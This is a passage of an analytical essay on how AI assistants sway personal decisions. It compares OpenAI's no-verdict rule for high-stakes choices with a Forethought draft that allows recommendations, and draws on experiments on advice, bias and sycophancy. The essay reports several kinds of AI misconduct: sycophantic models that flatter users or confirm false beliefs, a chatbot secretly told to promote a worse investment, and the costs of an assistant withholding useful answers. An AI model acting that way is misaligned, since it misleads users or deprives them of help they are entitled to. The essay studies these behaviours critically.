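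Checking an assistant's stated reasons is a good defence against undue influence when those reasons are facts. It works less well for claims about importance, such as "at your age, career growth should come first", because no source can settle them and users have to consult their own values, which the reply may have just influenced. It fails for omissions, because a user can verify every reason on a list without noticing that the assistant never mentioned their partner.

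The investment experiment made it unusually easy for people to check the reasons they were given. They could open cards with the arguments on both sides during the conversation, and the whole conversation was still on the screen when they made their second ranking. Personal arguments still changed more rankings than general ones. This doesn't prove that people failed to check, because every ranking was defensible and someone could have examined the arguments carefully and found them good enough. To find out whether users check reasons, researchers need to vary how good the reasons are.

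They could do this for a personal decision without knowing the right answer, by comparing the reasons with what users have said about themselves. Everyone would get the same recommendation to take the job. One group would get a reason that fits what they had told the assistant, a second would get one that contradicts it, such as the nightlife for someone who had said they never go out, and a third would get no reason. If 50% of the first group and 48% of the second took the job, hardly anyone would be checking the reasons, whereas figures of 50% and 35% would mean that many people were. Detecting a difference of ten points would take nearly 400 people in each group. Zheng and colleagues compared correct and faulty replies in a similar way, and the results were discouraging.

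To test whether users notice omissions, researchers could have the assistant leave out something the user had raised earlier, such as the partner's wish, and count how many users bring it up again before deciding. A third test would correct a reason after the decision. Suppose some users accept the job and say that low rents persuaded them, and the researchers then tell them that rents are high. If those users reconsider no more often than people who never mentioned rent, low rents probably weren't what persuaded them. All of these tests involve giving people bad advice, so they would have to use hypothetical offers or correct the advice before anyone signed a contract.

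An assistant can also make checking easier. Rahman and colleagues suggest showing an unpersonalised comparison beside the personal case, and asking users in advance what evidence would justify changing their minds. For the job offer, a user might write that they would accept only if the rent were lower than expected or their partner had a change of heart. If the assistant then argues from career prospects, the user can see that this reason wasn't on their list and consider whether they have learned something or only been persuaded.

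Such measures require effort, and users may dislike them. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues of interfaces that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. The versions that most reduced overreliance on the AI were also the least liked.

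## OpenAI's rule against answering, and what holding back costs the user

An assistant can withhold its conclusion instead of making its reasons easier to check. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon do this for "high-stakes personal decisions". *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives the example of a user asking, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" It says ChatGPT shouldn't answer that, but should help the user think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. The rule combines two of the four techniques, open questions and explicit reasons, with a ban on recommendations.

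OpenAI seems to have been thinking more about vulnerable users than about the scale of its influence. Earlier that year, it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. It also admitted that GPT-4o had, in rare cases, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It described its approach to personal challenges as "guiding—not deciding". A ban on verdicts helps against flattery, because a model that gives no verdict can't endorse the one the user hoped for. Rahman and colleagues' experiment with thinking partners suggests that the ban does less to reduce directional influence.

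OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", which means not steering them with an agenda but also giving critical feedback when appropriate. In the October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for "undermining human autonomy". These principles allow recommendations, because an honest opinion the user asked for isn't a hidden agenda.

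OpenAI's later explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, separates fixed rules from a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. If the rule about break-ups is a default, a user could turn it off by asking for a frank opinion, and a company that built a relationship coach on the same model could turn it off for all its customers. The most recent changes, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for August 2026, mainly concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises in users' questions.

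### A draft rule that allows recommendations

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a different rule, with draft text for documents like the Model Spec. The draft describes the assistant as an adviser rather than a decision-maker. It tells the assistant to ask clarifying questions, but also to give a recommendation if the user wants one and the assistant has enough context. If the assistant disagrees with the user, it should state its view, give its reason and move on. It should then help with whatever the user decides, unless the plan is harmful. The author spent only a couple of days on the draft and calls its conclusions very tentative.

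In the example of the job in another city, the assistant could start with the same questions under both rules. Under OpenAI's rule, it would then give the reasons for moving and for staying. Under Forethought's, it could add, "I'd turn it down, because you've told me you don't need the money and you'd miss your friends." The user can see this opinion and argue with it. A balanced reply from the same model may contain the same lean in its choice of pros and cons, where it is harder to spot. But an openly stated opinion probably influences the user more.

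Forethought's draft could itself produce directional influence. In one of its examples, a product manager feels like doing something else, and the assistant is supposed to mention work with a positive impact on society as one option. That may suit this person, but if a widely used assistant did the same for everyone who was tired of their job, it would push them all towards one kind of career. Forethought tries to limit this by telling the assistant to raise such points openly, and to hold back if the user would find them preachy. In another example, the assistant advises an executive to give more computing power to safety research and admits that its advice partly reflects a view about what benefits society, so the executive knows which way to correct for it.

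Forethought also tried its scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often went straight into a detailed analysis, even when they lacked the context to make it useful. On the question about computing power, the author found them too opinionated. This was an informal check of four scenarios, none of them about a relationship.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people consult AI on subjective personal questions, provides more systematic evidence. The researchers called a reply "oracular" if it directly supplied an interpretation, a decision or a script. The larger commercial models gave more oracular replies than small open ones. In one test, each model had to infer whether the user wanted to get a fast answer, learn something or work the matter out alone. GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "fast answer" in 49 to 58% of cases, compared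 with 0 to 8% for the open models. The prompts ranged from evening plans to messages for a friend, and all had originally received an oracular reply, so the test doesn't measure compliance with OpenAI's rule. But the results suggest that models don't hold back by default.

### An AI that gives answers and one that only asks

Holding back leaves users measurably worse off when one answer is better than another. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four groups. One had no AI, and another could click to consult one. The other two had to message an AI at least once before answering each question, and in one of these groups the AI was instructed to ask open questions instead of giving answers. All three groups with an AI used Google's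 Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Each task tested a known bias by varying a detail that shouldn't matter. The table shows how much that detail changed people's answers, so a smaller number means less bias. Some figures are derived from BIT's regression estimates.

| Bias | Effect measured | No AI | AI on request | AI shown | Reflective AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost | More people keep a worse venue if they have already paid for it | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
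| Outcome bias | More people abandon the better route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring | A random number raises the median estimate of daily US births | 24,000 | 10,000 | up to 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy effect | Fewer people choose the cheap subscription when a pointless option joins the list | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |

In the sunk-cost task, a club had booked a hotel room for its annual meeting, and then the local library offered a better room for free. When the club had already paid the hotel's full fee of 300, about 52% of people without AI kept the hotel. The AI that gave answers pointed out that the library was better whatever the club had spent, and the share fell to about 32%. The reflective AI asked questions instead, and about 53% kept the hotel. About 20 more people in every 100 therefore chose the worse room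 than with the AI that gave answers.

In the outcome task, participants imagined being taxi drivers with a choice of two routes to the airport. Drivers were late 11% of the time on one and 15% on the other. After taking the better route and getting stuck behind a truck, many participants switched to the worse one. The AI that gave answers removed about two-thirds of this effect. The same AI almost eliminated the influence of the random number in the anchoring task, where it could supply a good estimate. The reflective AI had no statistically significant effect on any of the four biases.

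Answers also did harm in one case. The AI that gave answers tripled the influence of a decoy, a print-only magazine subscription at the same price as print and online access together, which should not have affected people's choices. BIT's own tests suggest why. With the decoy on the list, the AI correctly explained that it pushes people towards the combined subscription, then recommended that subscription as the most logical choice. Without the decoy, it sometimes warned that the expensive option was there to make the cheap one look good. Following this advice would have moved people towards the combined subscription when the decoy was listed and away from it when it wasn't, for no good reason.

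BIT's short test of learning found no evidence that open questions teach people to think for themselves later, a benefit that could justify using them. BIT took the AI away and gave everyone two similar problems, about gym membership and a cinema ticket. The groups did not differ significantly in either bias.

The reflective AI did have a clear effect on a moral question. BIT gave participants the two trolley problems. Without AI, about 85% approved of switching the track and 14% approved of pushing the man. With the reflective AI, the figures were about 83% and 27%. BIT suggests that the AI's questions led people to notice what the two cases have in common and so to judge them more consistently. But people could also have become more consistent by approving less of switching the track, and that approval barely fell. An assistant that gave no answers still seems to have moved people in one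 direction on the question that depended most on their values.

Uneven drop-out weakens all these comparisons. Of those who started, 94% finished attentively in the group without AI, 83% in the group with AI on request, 70% in the group shown AI and 65% in the group with the reflective AI. Those who gave up differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that in the worst case these differences could greatly shrink or even reverse some of the results. Most of the drop-out came from having to use the AI at all, since the two groups that had to use it took almost the same time, just under ten minutes compared with six for the group without AI.

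### How accurate a recommendation has to be

Unlike personal decisions, the BIT tasks have better and worse answers. They show what people lose when an assistant withholds a good answer, but not how often it has one. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), which reports an experiment at the University of Bayreuth, also measured the harm from bad advice. Investors decided how much of a regular income to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Whatever the market does, the first is better for anyone investing up to 66 units at a time, and the second is better for larger amounts. With 45 units, for example, the first leaves 39.1 after fees and the second 37.8.

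Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. Other investors consulted a chatbot that the researchers presented as neutral but had secretly told to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random. Of these investors, 87.2% chose the better provider when the chatbot promoted it, but only 34.4% did when it promoted the worse one. Telling investors that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no significant difference. The experiment did not test a chatbot that explained the fees without recommending anything, so it compares advice only with no advice.

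Good advice raised the share of good choices by about 24 percentage points, and bad advice lowered it by about 29. A chatbot that is right with probability *r* would therefore help on average if 24*r* is greater than 29(1 − *r*), or if it is right more than about 55% of the time. GPT-5 mini, the model behind the chatbot, was right 99% of the time when the researchers asked it in a separate test to identify the better provider. Withholding its honest recommendation would therefore have cost investors money.

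In an invented example, 1,000 people ask an assistant whether to accept a job offer, and we know which option suits each of them by their own values. Accepting suits 500 and declining suits the other 500. After a balanced reply, 60% of each group choose what suits them, so 600 people choose well and 500 accept.

Now the assistant makes recommendations instead, but it leans towards the job. It correctly advises 450 of the first 500 people to accept and 350 of the second 500 to decline, so it is right for 800 people. Half of those who would otherwise have gone against its advice follow it.

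- Among the 800 with good advice, 320 would have chosen badly, and 160 of them now choose well.
- Among the 200 with bad advice, 120 would have chosen well, and 60 of them now choose badly.

A less careful assistant might simply tell everyone to accept. The table compares all three.

| Reply | Choose what suits them | Moved by the recommendation | Net shift towards the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
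| Balanced | 600 | – | – |
| Recommendation, right for 80% | 700 | 220 | 50 |
| "Accept" for everyone | 550 | 250 | 250 |

The careful assistant influences 220 people and shifts a net 50 towards the job, yet 100 more people end up with the option that suits them. A rule based only on influence would ban this assistant. The careless assistant influences only slightly more people, but leaves them worse off on average.

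If *b* is the share who choose well without a recommendation, *r* the share for whom the recommendation is right and *s* the share of those leaning against it who follow it, the gain is

*s*[*r*(1 − *b*) − (1 − *r*)*b*] = *s*(*r* − *b*).

If people follow good and bad advice equally readily, a recommendation helps on average when the assistant is right more often than users would be on their own. In the Bayreuth study, bad advice was less persuasive. It misled about 46% of those who would have chosen well, while good advice corrected about 65% of those who would have chosen badly, so the chatbot had to be right only 55% of the time, rather than 64%, to help on average.

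For a real personal decision, nobody can measure *r* or *b*. The assistant knows only what the user has typed, while the user also knows things like how their partner reacted to the job offer. This suggests that *b* is often higher than *r*, which supports OpenAI's rule. But the same user may be panicking or may have considered only the salary. If the choice is hard in Villiger's sense, neither option suits the user better, so a recommendation can't improve the choice, though it may end weeks of indecision.

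An assistant could keep much of the benefit of a recommendation by making it conditional. For example, it could say, "If you'd resent staying, I'd take the job, but if you'd be moving mainly for the money, I'd turn it down." This is more definite than a list of pros and cons, and people with different priorities still get different advice. The assistant still picks the condition, so it keeps some influence over what the user treats as decisive.

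### What followed from advice on real problems

In a UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% returned two to three weeks later and reported what they had done.

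Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed its suggestions about hobbies. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice, and 62% of those with the most severe problems followed it. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers or may have done the same without the advice.

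Many people followed the advice, but it brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up the difference had gone, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out anything more than a small average benefit. People who followed advice reported higher well-being than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. They may have been more ready to change something in their lives.

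If advice that three-quarters of people follow leaves them no happier, an assistant that withheld it under OpenAI's rule might deprive them of little while giving up much of its influence over them. The trial supports that argument only in part, because no group discussed a personal problem with an assistant that withheld advice. Talking about a problem may lower people's mood, and the advice may have made up for it. In that case, an assistant that discussed a problem with people but gave no advice could leave them worse off than either group in the trial.

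Luettgau and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of holding back when, within the trial, they told the model to give specific, actionable advice to some participants and general advice to others. They detected no difference in how many people followed the advice or in their well-being. But the number of concrete suggestions differed only slightly between the two groups, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that makes none.

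Well-being is also an incomplete measure of a good decision. Someone who turns down a job for their partner's sake may be no happier three weeks later and still be sure they chose rightly. The average could also hide harm to some people, so the researchers counted those whose symptoms of depression or anxiety became noticeably worse. The share was about 6 to 8% in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies.

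### What people ask for and what they say they want

Many users ask assistants to decide for them, and their number seems to be growing. Cheng and colleagues analysed 140,834 messages, written between December 2022 and August 2026, that 52 regular users in the US donated from their chat histories. Among subjective personal questions, the share asking the AI to choose a course of action rose over time, while the share asking it only to lay out possible approaches fell. One participant wrote that under stress, or when facing big decisions, they tended to "just ask AI to make decisions for me".

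People also ask an AI for verdicts more often than they ask each other. In one experiment, 520 participants discussed a decision of their own with a partner they believed was either an AI or another person. An LLM wrote all the replies. Participants asked for a decision in 13.9% of their messages to the supposed AI and 8.1% of those to the supposed human. An AI that follows a rule against answering therefore withholds something that users particularly want from it.

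On reflection, users want something different. The 52 donors ranked asking the AI for decisions fourth among their uses, but an analysis of their messages showed it was the most common. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to. Six leaned towards an assistant that tells them what to do, 22 preferred help in reaching their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal balance. Seeing how often they asked for verdicts may have made independence sound more attractive. Still, the most popular answer was a mixture, which OpenAI's rule doesn't allow when the decision is important.

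A model's manner also affects how often people ask it for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked regularly to a sycophantic, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. Requests for verdicts and other oracular help made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% of those to the challenging one and 4.4% of those to the balanced one. The differences are small, but they raise a concern about Forethought's proposal, because a model that contradicts people may encourage them to treat it as a judge.

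### Why approval ratings mislead

A developer that wanted to know how its rule affects users might check whether they rate balanced replies lower than recommendations. They probably would, but the result may depend on what they are asked. Cheng and colleagues trained several models to give less oracular replies and asked 200 people to compare these with the originals. People preferred the original replies overall, but they preferred the less oracular ones when asked which would better help them "develop their own interpretation".

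People can also approve of help that they come to regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with an AI, describes users who sent AI-written messages about a relationship. Some later felt that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Yet Cheng and colleagues report from earlier research that conversations in which an AI scripts such messages word for word can get higher approval ratings, and a user who rates the chat when it ends hasn't yet seen the partner's reply.

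The regrets reported in *Who's in Charge?* probably understate the problem. The study found no case in which users recognised that an AI had distorted their values, but it could detect such a case only if the user noticed the distortion and mentioned it in the same conversation. Other users ended relationships or moved house because of false beliefs that the AI had confirmed, and most expressed no regret. Neither high ratings nor an absence of complaints shows that a reply served someone well.

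Agreeable answers distort ratings further. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a comparison in which several models gave more sycophantic advice than people recruited online did. In related experiments that Cheng and other co-authors published in Science in 2026, people who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic model became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Someone who hears that they were right may well be pleased with the conversation. If ratings guide the model's training, the model learns to please. OpenAI responded to its over-agreeable update partly by changing how it uses feedback.

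Low ratings for balanced replies don't prove that those replies are good for people, either, since users may dislike them for being unhelpful. To find out, a developer could record users' priorities before the conversation, then let the assistant give a recommendation to a random half of those who ask for one. A month later, researchers would ask both halves whether they had decided, how long it took, whether the choice fitted their stated priorities, and whether they would choose the same again. Comparing the answers would show how much users lose when the assistant holds back. Comparing the share who accepted the job in each half would show whether the recommendations pushed people in one direction.

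### When balance misleads

OpenAI's example question, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", can have an answer. Suppose the user adds that he hit her last week. A balanced reply might list three reasons to stay (he can be affectionate, they share a flat and they have been together for years) and three to leave (they quarrel, they want different things and he hit her). Every item is true and the two sides are the same length, but the list presents violence as one drawback among several, to be weighed against the convenience of a shared flat. A reader could reasonably infer that the assistant treats the situation as ordinary.

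This is false balance, which means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence doesn't support them equally. The limits of a pros-and-cons list matter most here because the user may already be making excuses for him. An open question such as "What matters most to you in this relationship?" has the same fault because it ignores the most important thing she said.

The assistant can avoid false balance without taking over the decision. It should say plainly that the violence is not her fault and that she may be in danger, and tell her how to reach a domestic violence service. It should be more careful about telling her whether to leave, and especially when and how, because leaving can itself be dangerous and he may be able to read her messages. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* lists domestic violence among the problems where advice must come from the right sources, fit the person's actual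 situation and lead to steps that are safe and feasible. Even if leaving is right, telling her to leave tonight could ignore her situation and be unsafe or impractical.

OpenAI's post makes no exception for violence in its rule about break-ups, though it promises to direct people in distress to suitable help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also says the model should "support and respect users' real-world relationships". Although this is good advice about most relationships, it would also need an exception for violent ones. Forethought's draft handles violent relationships more easily, because it tells the assistant to speak up whenever a person of integrity would feel obliged to.

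Any exception will include some people by mistake, since the assistant hears only one side and users don't always describe events clearly. Suppose 1,000 users ask whether to leave a partner, and 40 of the partners are violent. The assistant recognises 36 of these cases, but also mistakes an ordinary quarrel for violence in 5% of the other 960, which is 48 people. More than half of the 84 users it flags are therefore not with a violent partner. If it explains its concern and offers a helpline number, those 48 spend a minute reading and can correct the misunderstanding. If it tells all 84 to leave, it pushes 48 people to end a relationship over violence that never happened.
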